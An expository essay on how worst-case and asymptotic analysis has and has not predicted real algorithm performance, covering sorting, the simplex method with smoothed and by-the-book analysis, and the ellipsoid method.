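# How well worst-case and asymptotic theory has predicted real algorithm behavior

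## What worst-case and asymptotic theorems say, and how to test them against practice

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns. In the analysis of algorithms, computer scientists prove theorems about these procedures, most often about how many steps they take. They also prove theorems about how accurate a trained model will be on new data and whether a program meets its specification. All of these theorems can be checked by running the programs, and the results are mixed. People have used some theorems to forecast the resources an algorithm needs to within one percent, but forecasts based on others have missed by enormous factors. This record matters more now that researchers offer the same kinds of theorems as grounds for trusting AI systems.

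### Instances, steps and bounds

An instance is one particular input to an algorithm. Sorting is a problem, and the list 7, 2, 5 is an instance of it, of size three. Size usually means the number of items in the input; for problems about whole numbers it means the number of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's worst-case time at size n as the largest number of basic steps it takes on any instance of that size. A worst-case bound is a limit on the cost that holds for every such instance. Average-case analysis gives the expected cost when instances come from a stated probability distribution. (Smoothed analysis, a mixture of the two, owes its fame to the simplex method for linear programming.)

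Insertion sort shows how far the average and worst cases can differ from the best case. The algorithm takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each to the left past any larger items. According to the lecture slides in Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms*, this takes about N comparisons on a list of N items already in ascending order, N²/4 on average for a list in random order, and N²/2 for a list in descending order. Sorting a million items can therefore take from about one million to 500 billion comparisons, depending on their initial order.

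The standard textbook definition of a step comes from the unit-cost model, an idealized computer in which every operation and every memory access counts as one step. McGeoch (2001), in *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, recalled that around 1970 a programmer could get quite accurate running times by assigning time units to the steps in such a count, but that later machines, with their layers of fast and slow memory, made this much harder.

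Most theorems in the field are asymptotic. They describe how a cost behaves as the input grows without limit, usually ignoring constant factors. The standard notation, big-O, expresses an upper bound. A cost T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Ω(f(n)) expresses the matching lower bound, T(n) ≥ c·f(n), and Θ(f(n)) means that both hold. Both c and n₀ can be arbitrarily large. A cost of n³/1000 is not O(n²), although it stays below n² until n reaches 1,000.

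A lower bound can also apply to a problem, limiting every possible algorithm for it. McGeoch's example is selection, which means finding the r-th smallest of n numbers. Any correct method has to look at every number, so the problem has a lower bound of Ω(n). A simple method picks one number, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and continues in whichever part holds the answer. This method takes O(n) time on average, but O(n²) when the picks are unlucky and each eliminates only one number.

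An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, so each extra unit of size multiplies the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two old procedures that show the difference. Euclid's method for testing whether two numbers share a factor takes at most about five steps per decimal digit. Trial division looks for the factors of a number x by testing every smaller number, which takes about x steps, and x doubles with every extra binary digit. For numbers of 60 binary digits, Euclid's method needs at most about 90 steps, while trial division at one step a second would take longer than the universe has existed. With a computer a thousand times faster, trial division could handle numbers only ten binary digits longer in the same time.

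One slow algorithm does not prove that a problem is hard, since a faster one may exist. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and nobody has proved that none exists. The question of whether one exists, known as P versus NP, dates from 1971. It was still open in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by a group of AI agents to resolve it.

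### Constant factors and the crossing point

The constants that big-O leaves out can determine which algorithm is faster on small inputs. Suppose one sorting program takes 2n² steps on n items and another takes 50·n·log₂n, where log₂n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. The second program has the better growth rate but a larger constant. The two costs are equal when n = 25·log₂n, near n = 190.

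| Items (n) | Steps at 2n² | Steps at 50·n·log₂n | First cost divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,661 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 33,219 | 0.60 |
| 190 | 72,200 | about 71,900 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | about 498,000 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 trillion | about 997 million | about 2,000 |

A lecture page at Washington State University compares a quadratic sorting program with one that has a better asymptotic bound. On the same machine, the quadratic program is eight times faster for ten items but about two thousand times slower for a million. Even on a machine a hundred times faster, the quadratic program takes 5.56 hours to sort a million numbers, while the other program takes under 17 minutes on the slower machine.

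McGeoch describes a more extreme comparison that Jon Bentley ran on real machines. A linear-time program on low-end 1980s technology took 19.5n milliseconds, and a cubic-time program on high-end 1999 technology took 0.58n³ nanoseconds. The cubic program was faster up to about n = 5,800, where both took around two minutes. At n = 100,000 it took seven days and the linear program took 32 minutes. McGeoch's rough rule, based on this and similar reports, is that a change of computer, compiler or programmer alters running time by a factor of 2 to 100, that improving the growth rate by a factor of n or more can outweigh all of that, and that an improvement smaller than about log n will probably make little difference.

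### Routine successes

Sorting is a good test of the theory because the formulas include constants and anyone can repeat the measurements. Insertion sort on a random list of N items should average N²/4 comparisons, with a standard deviation of N^1.5/6. For N = 40,000, that is 400 million comparisons with a standard deviation of 1.3 million. The Princeton University slides report between 399.7 and 401.6 million comparisons in four runs. For N = 200,000, the formula gives 10 billion, and the measured count was 9.9997 billion.

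Mergesort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, provides a sharper test because the lecturers first tried to predict its behavior without the theory. They fitted a straight line to small runs and got a rule of 20N comparisons for N items. The rule was fairly accurate at four million items, where it predicted 80 million comparisons and the actual count was 82.7 million. At 50 million items it predicted 1 billion, 18% below the actual 1.216 billion. The mathematical argument is that a list of N items can be halved log₂N times and merging takes at most N comparisons at each level, so the total is at most N·log₂N. For 50 million items, this upper bound is 1.279 billion, about 5% above the actual count.

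These forecasts include constants, which a plain big-O statement does not. In Lipton's *How To Avoid O-Abuse and Bribes* (2009), the Princeton computer scientist Robert Sedgewick argues that an experiment cannot test a big-O claim. The definition supports him, because a large enough constant c or threshold n₀ will fit any measurements. Sedgewick nevertheless finds the notation "widely misused to predict and compare algorithm performance." The remedy is to propose a formula with a constant, T(N) ≈ a·N^b, and test it by doubling N. Doubling N multiplies the running time by 2^b, which gives b, and one measured time then gives a. Princeton lecturers timed insertion sort with a wristwatch at 5.6 seconds for 40,000 numbers and 23 seconds for 80,000. The ratio is 4.1, so b is very close to 2, and a million numbers should take about an hour. Their slides also show mergesort sorting four million numbers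 in a little over three seconds.

Another set of slides from Princeton University lists avoiding performance bugs as the primary practical reason for analyzing algorithms. A famous commercial example comes from *How I cut GTA Online loading times by 70%* (2021), in which a programmer who signs as t0st explains why Rockstar's game *GTA Online* had been slow to load for seven years. At every start, the game read a catalog of about 63,000 items and, before storing each one, compared it with all the items already stored. That makes (n² + n)/2 comparisons, nearly two billion, to look for duplicates that the catalog did not contain. Putting 63,000 into this formula would have been enough to foresee the problem without a profiler. The routine that read the catalog similarly wasted time by repeatedly measuring the length of the remaining text. Patches for both faults cut loading from six minutes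 to one minute and 50 seconds, and Rockstar released its own fix about two weeks later.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, asked whether newer algorithms with better growth rates tend to have larger constants, as the 50 in the example above would suggest. They collected 113 families of algorithms that textbook writers thought worth discussing, where a family is all the algorithms for one problem. For 65% of the families, they could reconstruct the step counts of the first and latest algorithms, constants included. At n = one million, the improvement was nearly the same with the constants as without them, and they concluded that inflated constants are "the exception, rather than the rule." This is good evidence about step counts in those families. It is weaker evidence about the other 35% because, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, complicated algorithms may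 both have steps that are harder to count and have worse constants. They did not measure running times, so their result is not evidence about those.

Cases in which theory correctly predicted practice rarely get written up, since journals are unlikely to publish another report that mergesort beat insertion sort. Even the *GTA Online* story spread because a large studio had missed something elementary. Most well-known cases are ones in which practice surprised the theorists, so they over-represent failures. Teaching is biased towards successes, and Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, warns that the "cherrypicked successes" of undergraduate courses can lead students to overestimate how widely worst-case analysis applies. Neither set of cases can be used to estimate a failure rate, but the well-known ones can show how a gap between theorem and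 practice arises.

### Three uses of a theorem

Roughgarden distinguishes three goals in the analysis of algorithms: predicting performance, ranking algorithms, and guiding the design of new ones. Worst-case analysis predicts performance accurately only where performance varies little among inputs of the same size, which is true of mergesort but not of insertion sort. Roughgarden gives its rankings "a middling grade", since they are reliable for many textbook problems and misleading for others. Its value for design is much clearer. Researchers have competed for over half a century to lower worst-case bounds, and have produced thousands of algorithms, many of them useful. Sherry and Thompson's data are consistent with this. In 14% of their algorithm families the gains were exponential, typically because a problem that first took exponential time came to take polynomial time, and no improvement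 in hardware has matched that.

A theorem can serve one of these goals and fail another. For selection, researchers found a variant of the simple method that picks its dividing number more carefully and takes O(n) time in the worst case. This result matches the lower bound, so it settles how hard the problem is. But it is a poor guide to which program to run because, according to McGeoch, people generally consider the variant too complicated and slow to be useful.

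The main argument for worst-case analysis is that it requires no model of the data. Someone writing a programming language's default sorting routine cannot know what lists people will give it, but doesn't need to if the routine has a good worst-case bound, because the bound holds for every list. Roughgarden adds that the mathematics is often easier than in average-case analysis, and that remarkably many basic problems have algorithms with excellent worst-case bounds.

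Average-case results can depend heavily on the chosen distribution. Roughgarden's earlier article *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2019) gives an example about finding a hidden group in a network. A coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other, and then k people chosen at random are all made acquainted. If k is large enough, simply picking the k people with the most acquaintances finds the group with high probability. But suppose an opponent, who chooses inputs to make the algorithm do badly, removes some of the links between the group and outsiders. If anything, the group now stands out more, but its members no longer have unusually many acquaintances, so the method fails. The theorem still holds for the coin-toss network, but it is no use for networks that differ from it in this way.

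The lack of a data model is also a weakness, because real inputs often have structure that makes them easy, and a pure worst-case bound cannot reflect it. This is how the simplex method came to have an excellent reputation despite its exponential worst case. Roughgarden calls the implicit assumption a "Murphy's Law" model, in which the input is always the worst one for the algorithm, and finds it rather paranoid outside security. A bound can therefore be sound as a guarantee but misleading as a forecast. A guarantee that no input will take more than an hour holds even if every input takes a second, but using an hour to forecast the usual running time would overestimate it by a factor of 3,600.

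### Four questions for each case

When theory and practice disagree, the cause is usually a wrong inference from the theorem, which is almost never false. For example, a programmer who has learned that n·log n beats n² might install the 50·n·log₂n program to sort lists of 100 numbers. That takes 66% more steps than the quadratic program. The theorem covers only n beyond some n₀, and the programmer assumed that 100 was beyond it. People also mistake a worst-case bound for the typical number of steps, or a count of steps for a count of seconds, though caches can make step counts a poor guide to running time. Others compare two upper bounds as if they were the actual step counts, although an algorithm with a proven bound of O(n²) may run faster than that on every input, even if nobody has yet been able to prove it.

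Four questions help to locate the fault:

1. What is the exact statement of the theorem?
2. What did people measure?
3. Which precondition failed, or which quantity did the theorem leave out? (A precondition is an assumption that must hold for the theorem's conclusion to apply.)
4. Could users have known beforehand?

The answers are easy for the programmer with the short lists. The statement concerned large n, the measurements were at n = 100, the omitted quantity was the constant 50, and the programmer could have found it by spending an afternoon counting steps. The fourth question, whether users could have checked the failed assumption in advance, is often much harder. They can count constants and can sometimes inspect a sample of the inputs, but they have no comparable way to check an assumption about future inputs or about what an opponent will try. If users could have checked the failed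 assumption, the remedy is to check it next time. If they could learn of it only from the failure, then other theorems that rest on assumptions of that sort deserve less trust, even if their proofs are sound.

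## The simplex method: an exponential worst case that users rarely meet

Linear programming maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity, such as profit or cost, within linear limits, such as the hours available on a machine. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for such problems, and people have used it since early 1948. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a proof that the method can take exponentially many steps. By then it had worked well in practice for over twenty years, and it remains one of the most popular ways to solve linear programs. Theorists have since tried three kinds of analysis to explain its speed, but none yet predicts the number of steps.

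### Vertices, edges and pivots

A linear program is the problem of maximizing c·x subject to Ax ≤ b. The list x contains the d variables, and c gives the value of one unit of each. Each of the n rows of the table A, with the matching entry of b, expresses one constraint.

Suppose a bakery earns $3 on a tray of bread and $2 on a tray of cakes. It can sell at most four trays of bread and three of cakes, and its oven holds five trays. With x trays of bread and y of cakes, the program is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to x ≤ 4, y ≤ 3, x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The feasible points, which satisfy all five constraints, form a pentagon with corners at (0,0), (4,0), (4,1), (2,3) and (0,3). With three variables they form a solid with flat faces, and with more variables a higher-dimensional polyhedron. The search for an optimum can be limited to the corners, or vertices, because if a bounded program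 has a solution, at least one vertex is optimal.

The simplex method starts at a vertex and moves along an edge to a neighboring vertex with a better value. Each move is called a pivot. The method stops when no neighbor is better, and since the polyhedron has no dents, that vertex is the best overall. In the bakery example, if the method starts at (0,0) and increases bread first, it moves to (4,0), worth $12, and then to (4,1), worth $14, where it stops. If it increases cakes first, it passes through (0,3) and (2,3) and needs three pivots to reach the same vertex.

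A pivot rule determines which improving edge the simplex method follows. Dantzig's original rule increases the variable with the greatest gain per unit, which is bread in this case. The steepest-edge rule takes the edge with the greatest gain per unit of length, and Bland's rule takes the first improving variable in a fixed numbering. The simplex method is therefore a family of algorithms, and theorems about it usually apply to one pivot rule.

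In a program with d variables, at least d constraints hold with equality at each vertex. A program with 1,000 variables and 2,000 constraints, which is modest by industrial standards, therefore has at most as many vertices as there are ways to choose 1,000 constraints from 2,000, or about 10^600. Checking that many one by one would be infeasible, so the simplex method's usefulness depends on how many it visits.

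### The Klee-Minty cube

Klee and Minty described a family of programs, one for each number of variables, whose feasible points form a slightly squashed cube. Rote (2026), in *Estimating the Number of Nodes and Paths in a DAG*, gives a version whose vertices have whole-number coordinates. In three dimensions, the task is to maximize x₃ subject to:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 − x₁
- x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ 7 − x₂

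At a vertex, each variable is at its lower or upper limit, so there are eight vertices. Moving along an edge switches one variable to its other limit, and the values of the later variables adjust so that each stays at its own limit. If the pivot rule always switches the lowest-numbered variable that will raise x₃, the method visits every vertex when it starts from (0,0,0).

| Vertex (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Value of x₃ | Variable that switches next |
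|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | x₁ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x₂ |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 | x₁ |
| (0, 3, 3) | 3 | x₃ |
| (0, 3, 4) | 4 | x₁ |
| (1, 2, 5) | 5 | x₂ |
| (1, 1, 6) | 6 | x₁ |
| (0, 0, 7) | 7 | none |

The first four vertices lie on the floor of the solid, where x₃ = x₂. Raising x₃ there requires raising x₂, so the method follows the whole path of the two-variable version. It then crosses to the ceiling, where x₃ = 7 − x₂. There x₃ rises as x₂ falls, so the method retraces the two-variable path backward. Each further variable adds a floor and ceiling in the same way, so the number of pivots doubles and increases by one. The counts are 1, 3, 7 and 15 for one to four variables, and 2^d − 1 for d variables. With 50 variables and only 100 constraints, the method needs about 10^15 pivots, which would take 36 years at a million pivots per second.

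An edge also leads from (0,0,0) to (0,0,7), so a rule that switched x₃ first would finish in one pivot. Choosing at random among the improving edges works well too. Rote found that ten million random walks up the ten-dimensional cube visited 15.7 of its 1,024 vertices on average, and none visited more than 78.

Changing the pivot rule does not remove the problem. Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that theorists have found programs that force exponentially many pivots for almost every major rule. For d variables and n constraints, the best worst-case bound for any simplex method is an expected 2^O(√(d·log(1 + n/d))) pivots, achieved by a randomized version. The hidden constant is in the exponent, so a small change in it greatly changes the bound. For 1,000 variables and 2,000 constraints, a constant of 1 would give about 10^10 pivots and a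 constant of 3 about 10^30.

For decades nobody knew whether a better pivot rule might be fast on every linear program. Such a rule would require a short path between any two vertices, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that there is always a path whose number of edges is bounded by a polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI published a disproof on November 24, 2026. On some polyhedra even the shortest path between two vertices exceeds any polynomial bound, so no pivot rule can make a method that moves from vertex to vertex run in polynomial time on every program. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects little practical effect. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

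### Pivot counts in practice

Since the 1950s, practitioners have reported that the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the linear program. At that rate, a program with 1,000 variables and 2,000 constraints takes thousands of pivots. A Klee-Minty cube of the same size takes about 10^301 pivots.

These figures do not conflict, because Klee and Minty's theorem does not concern how often such slow programs occur. Users had years of experience with the method and so did not treat the theorem as a forecast, though their experience could not guarantee that programs from a new industry would behave like the old ones. They also risked little, because they could notice a slow run, stop it, and try another pivot rule or an interior-point method, which has a polynomial bound. A run that finishes normally returns an optimal vertex however long it took.

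### Borgwardt's random programs

In the 1970s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt and others began to study the average case. In Borgwardt's model, the rows of A come independently from a distribution that favors no direction. For normally distributed entries, the simplex method with the shadow vertex rule, which follows the outline of the polyhedron's shadow, takes an expected Θ(d^(3/2)·√(log n)) pivots. With 1,000 variables, 2,000 constraints and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 87,000. That is too high by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100, but much closer to practice than an exponential bound. Other theorists obtained polynomial results with different distributions, including one in which the constraints stay fixed and a coin toss decides which way each inequality points.

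These results are limited because they average over random programs, which lack the structure of real ones. In a factory's production plan, one constraint might involve only this month's stock of a part, last month's stock and this month's output, whereas a constraint with independent random coefficients involves every variable in the plan. Bach and Huiberts call the lack of recognizable structure a major weakness of average-case analysis. The programs that resemble any particular real one also make up an exponentially small share of all random programs, so they could all be slow without noticeably raising the average.

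### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to deal with this weakness. An opponent first chooses any linear program, scaled so that each row of the combined table (A, b) has length at most 1. Nature then adds an independent, normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every entry of A and b. The smoothed cost is the expected number of pivots on the altered program, for the worst choice the opponent could have made:

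smoothed cost = max over (A, b, c) of E[pivots on (A + noise, b + noise, c)]

As σ approaches 0, this becomes the worst case, and as σ grows, the noise outweighs the opponent's program and the result approaches Borgwardt's average case. Small values of σ are the interesting ones. In a row of 1,000 equal entries with Euclidean length 1, each entry is about 0.03, and noise with σ = 10^(−6) changes it by around three parts in 100,000. If the expected running time is still polynomial in n, d and 1/σ, then nearly every program close to a slow one must be fast.

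The proof uses the shadow vertex rule. This rule needs a second objective, c′, for which the starting vertex is already optimal. The shadow is the polygon formed by projecting the polyhedron onto the plane that contains both c and c′. The method follows the polygon's boundary from the corner that is best for c′ to the corner that is best for c, so the number of pivots cannot exceed the number of corners.

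A walk around a polygon turns through 360 degrees in total, so if every corner turned by at least a tenth of a degree, there could be at most 3,600 corners. An opponent can design a polyhedron whose shadow has exponentially many corners, but only by making the turns or the edges tiny. Random noise makes such tiny turns and edges unlikely, and the proofs use this to bound the expected number of corners.

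Spielman and Teng also had to find a starting vertex and a second objective without spoiling the randomness, which made their bound much larger. Their final bound was O(σ^(−30)·d^55·n^86) pivots. For 1,000 variables, 2,000 constraints, σ = 10^(−6) and a hidden constant of 1, this is about 10^629 pivots. The program has at most 10^600 vertices and the method never returns to one, so the bound is vacuous at this size. It was still an asymptotic breakthrough, because it proved that the method's smoothed complexity is polynomial.

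Amit Deshpande and Spielman reduced the bound on the number of corners in the shadow in 2005, as did Roman Vershynin in 2009; Daniel Dadush and Sophie Huiberts in 2018; and Huiberts, Yin Tat Lee and Xinzhi Zhang in 2023. Bach and Huiberts proved their bound in 2025. The last column below gives the values of the leading terms for the same program, again with hidden constants of 1 and natural logarithms.

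| Bound | Leading term | Corners at d = 1,000, n = 2,000, σ = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^(−6)·d³·n | 2 × 10^48 |
| Deshpande and Spielman | σ^(−2)·d·n²·log n | 3 × 10^22 |
| Vershynin | σ^(−4)·d³ | 10^33 |
| Dadush and Huiberts | σ^(−2)·d²·√(log n) | 3 × 10^18 |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang | σ^(−3/2)·d^(13/4)·(log n)^(7/4) | 2 × 10^20 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) | 6 × 10^12 |

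The figures do not fall steadily, because most of these papers were written to improve the exponent of one quantity, and some made another part of the bound worse. Vershynin almost eliminated the dependence on the number of constraints but worsened the dependence on the noise. The 2023 bound has a better power of σ than the 2018 bound, but for this program it is smaller only if σ is below about 2 × 10^(−10). Ranking the two bounds by their noise exponents would therefore give the wrong order at σ = 10^(−6).

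Bach and Huiberts improved the upper bound by letting the algorithm choose one of its two objectives at random, which makes an awkward projection unlikely whatever the data. Earlier proofs fixed both objectives in advance and relied on noise in the data to prevent such a projection. Bach and Huiberts also proved a lower bound of Ω(σ^(−1/2)·d^(1/2)·ln(4/σ)^(−1/4)) on the distance between vertices, which applies to every pivot rule. Apart from logarithmic factors, both bounds have the same power of σ, so no simplex method can depend less on the noise across all programs.

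The upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on the noise. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies both by about ten, but they still leave an enormous range for the number of pivots. The lower bound concerns programs with (4/σ)^d constraints, which is about 10^6602 for d = 1,000 and σ = 10^(−6). Even for a program that large, the explicit version of the formula guarantees only about 170 pivots.

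The upper bound of 6 × 10^12 pivots is around a billion times higher than the few thousand that users see in practice. At a million pivots per second, the bound corresponds to ten weeks and the observed count to a fraction of a second. The bound also grows too fast. Doubling both dimensions multiplies it by nearly eight but only about doubles the observed count. Smoothed analysis thus explains why the simplex method need not take exponential time on slightly noisy programs, but does not predict its running time. Even as an explanation, its usefulness depends on whether real programs resemble noisy ones.

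### Objections to the noise

Four researchers, including two who had proved the 2025 bound, dispute that resemblance in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025). They accept the theorems but argue that the noise has no convincing interpretation. Their most basic objection is that adding normally distributed noise makes every entry of A nonzero. In most real programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Sparse programs, which include the known worst cases as well as most real programs, therefore have probability zero in the smoothed model.

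Spielman and Teng saw this problem and suggested adding noise only to the nonzero entries. Bach and colleagues show that an exponential case survives. They take the squashed unit cube in the form

εx_(j−1) ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_(j−1)

and point out that Bland's rule takes an exponentially long path for any ε between 0 and 1/2. The different copies of ε need not be equal. If every ε starts at 1/4, small changes leave all of them inside this range, and the method follows the same long path. This rules out a general theorem for zero-preserving noise that would cover Bland's rule. It leaves open whether the rules in commercial solvers would fare better.

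Another possible interpretation is that the noise represents errors in measuring or recording the data. Here the objection comes from a well-known test program, PILOT4. One of its constraints contains coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256, which look like imprecise measurements. Yet when random changes of up to 0.1% hit these coefficients independently, the original solution violates the constraint by an average of 150% of its right-hand side. The digits evidently depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. (The example does not show that the altered program takes more or fewer pivots, only that independent noise is a poor description of its data.)

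The advice in solver manuals also conflicts with the idea that noise represents rounding. Solver makers recommend whole numbers where possible and otherwise as many digits as the computer can store, because careless rounding can make exactly dependent constraints almost dependent, which causes numerical trouble. Smoothed bounds improve as σ grows, which suggests instead that less precise data should make the method faster.

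### Analysis by the book

Bach and colleagues propose starting with the software instead. In their by-the-book analysis, researchers first study how programmers implement an algorithm and what inputs users give it. They then choose mathematical assumptions that fit these observations, and prove a bound last. This order is meant to stop theorists from choosing a parameter because it makes the proof work and justifying it later.

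They read the source code of two open-source solvers, Glop and HiGHS, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. All four allow small violations of the constraints, typically up to 10^(−6) or 10^(−7), because a computer that stores about 16 significant digits can lose many of them when solving a large system of equations. With a tolerance of 10^(−6), a solver would let the bakery sell 4.000001 trays of bread.

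Developers use this freedom to alter programs on purpose. A solver might replace the bakery's limit of 4 with a random number between 4 and 4.000001 before it starts. They usually do this to prevent stalling, which can happen when many constraints meet at the same vertex and pivots bring no progress. Developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed that all their simplex codes perturb programs this way, in proportion to the tolerance, and the MOSEK developers said that larger perturbations help when the method stalls. Glop has the option but leaves it off by default. Before this work, there was no theoretical explanation of why larger perturbations help.

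The new analysis adds noise where solvers can add it, in the limits b and the lower bounds on the variables. The table A stays unchanged, including its zeros, and the solution still satisfies the original constraints to within the tolerance. In the proof, the noise ensures that at a typical vertex on the path, the constraints that do not define the vertex have some slack. Most pivots must therefore make measurable progress, and the size of the polyhedron limits the total progress possible.

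The analysis measures this size by the mean width, M. To find it, squeeze the polyhedron between two parallel walls, record the distance between them, and average over all directions. If t is the tolerance on constraints, s is the tolerance on optimality and N limits the size of the objective, then the expected number of pivots from a random feasible vertex to the solution is at most about:

102 + 316·d^(3/2)·ln(n + d)·√[(M/t)·ln(6742·d³·N·ln³(n + d)/(s·t))]

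Bach and colleagues suggest M ≤ 1,000, s = t = 10^(−6) and N < 10^9 as reasonable values. At the upper limits of M and N, with d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, the logarithm under the root is about 84 and the bound is about 2 × 10^13 pivots. That bound excludes the work of finding a feasible vertex, for which they prove a bound with similar growth.

That is higher than the 6 × 10^12 from smoothed analysis, but the smoothed figure assumes that an unknown constant equals 1. If the 316 is also replaced by 1, the new bound is about 7 × 10^10. Either way, the new bound is at least ten million times higher than real pivot counts.

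### Which assumptions users can check

The advantage of the new bound is that a user can estimate what goes into it. Nobody can look at a program and read off the σ that nature supposedly added, but the tolerances are solver settings and the mean width is measurable. Bach and colleagues measured it on two public collections of test programs, NETLIB and MIPLIB 2017, by maximizing and minimizing in 100 random directions for each program. (For MIPLIB, whose problems require some variables to be whole numbers, they dropped that requirement.)

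| Mean width | MIPLIB programs | NETLIB programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 46 | 7 |
| 10 to 100 | 65 | 7 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 54 | 26 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 10 | 12 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 2 | 6 |

The MIPLIB results largely support the assumption that M is at most 1,000. (The classes add up to 177 programs, although the paper gives the total as 186.) But 18 of the 58 NETLIB programs, almost a third, violate it with a mean width above 10,000. Because the bound grows with the square root of M, a width of a million would make it about 32 times larger than a width of 1,000 would. Bach and colleagues suspect that these programs use badly chosen units. Solvers often correct this automatically before they start, but the experiment did not include that correction. It also left out the other 56 NETLIB programs because the solver reported them as unbounded or infeasible. If the feasible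 region is unbounded, the mean width can be infinite, and the bound then gives no information.

The formula also gets the direction of an effect right where smoothed analysis seems to get it wrong. A larger tolerance permits larger perturbations and lowers the bound, which matches what developers have seen, and the formula doesn't imply that users should supply rougher data. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture strengthens this explanation, because it means that a method that visits only exact vertices cannot be polynomial on every program, while perturbed methods have a bound that is polynomial in the dimensions and the measured quantities. Huiberts concludes that perturbations "*provably* speed up the simplex method."

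The method in the theorem still differs from those in solvers. It uses exact arithmetic, whereas solvers have tolerances because of rounding errors. It follows the shadow vertex rule, which is rarely used because it is hard to follow reliably with rounded numbers. Most solvers use versions of steepest edge, for which theorists lack the tools to prove a comparable bound. The method also needs an exact ratio test, which calculates how far to move along an edge before another constraint blocks the way. Leading solvers use a looser test that tolerates small violations. Finally, the method perturbs the limits once, at the start, with noise from a particular distribution. HiGHS draws its perturbations uniformly from an interval and applies the initial ones to the objective, and solvers may add more during a run. Bach and colleagues list these differences themselves, and do not know whether their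 distribution would work better or worse than the uniform one in a real solver.

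## The ellipsoid method and fast multiplication: good bounds on slow programs

The simplex method works well despite its terrible worst-case bound. Conversely, an algorithm can have a better bound than its rivals but run slower on every input that arises in practice. The ellipsoid method for linear programming is a famous example, and some algorithms for multiplying matrices and whole numbers are far more extreme ones.

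### Khachiyan's ellipsoids

When Klee and Minty published their cube in 1972, nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve every linear program in polynomial time. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method could. Naum Shor, David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski had developed the method for a wider class of problems.

The ellipsoid method looks for a point that satisfies a list of constraints. To find a plan that earns at least $13 for the bakery in the previous section, one can add the constraint 3x + 2y ≥ 13. The plans that satisfy all the constraints form a triangle of area 0.25. The method starts with a circle large enough to contain this triangle, such as one of radius 10 around (0,0). The plan at the center earns nothing, which violates the new constraint. All solutions must lie on one side of a line through the center, so the method discards the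 other half of the circle and draws the smallest ellipse around the half that remains. The plan at the center of this ellipse, about (2.77, 1.85), earns $12.02, which is still too low. The next center, (4.62, 3.08), earns enough but exceeds the oven's capacity, so the method uses the capacity constraint for the next cut.

Each ellipse contains the whole triangle and has 77% of the area of the one before. The area starts at 314 and would fall below 0.25 after 28 cuts, too small to contain the triangle, so one of the first 28 centers must be a solution. The simplex method needed two or three pivots to find the best plan.

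With d variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). If the program takes L binary digits to write down, then L limits both how large the first ellipsoid has to be and how small the set of solutions can be (once the constraints are loosened slightly). The method therefore stops within O(d²L) steps. Each step takes about d² operations to update the ellipsoid, plus the work of finding a violated constraint, so the total is polynomial.

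With 1,000 variables, each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only 0.05%. Gaining one more decimal digit in each variable requires making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction, which reduces its volume by a factor of 10^1000. That takes 4.6 million steps, and six digits take 28 million. Each step updates a table of a million numbers. The simplex method typically takes a few thousand pivots on a linear program of this size.

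The ellipsoid method cannot run much faster on easy programs, because the fraction of volume removed by a cut through the center depends only on the number of variables. (Deeper cuts, which are possible when the center violates a constraint by a wide margin, help somewhat.) Its worst-case bound is therefore close to its ordinary running time, unlike the simplex bound, which describes rare cases. Rounding errors are also a problem, since the ellipsoids can become extremely thin. Roughgarden's *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* lists the ellipsoid method among polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming that are "unusable in practice."

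The *New York Times* put Khachiyan's result on its front page in November 1979 under the headline "A Soviet Discovery Rocks World of Mathematics." Some newspapers connected it with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Khachiyan's theorem does not apply to that problem, whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete. The reports also treated a polynomial bound as news about computing speed, although anyone with the formula could have done the arithmetic above.

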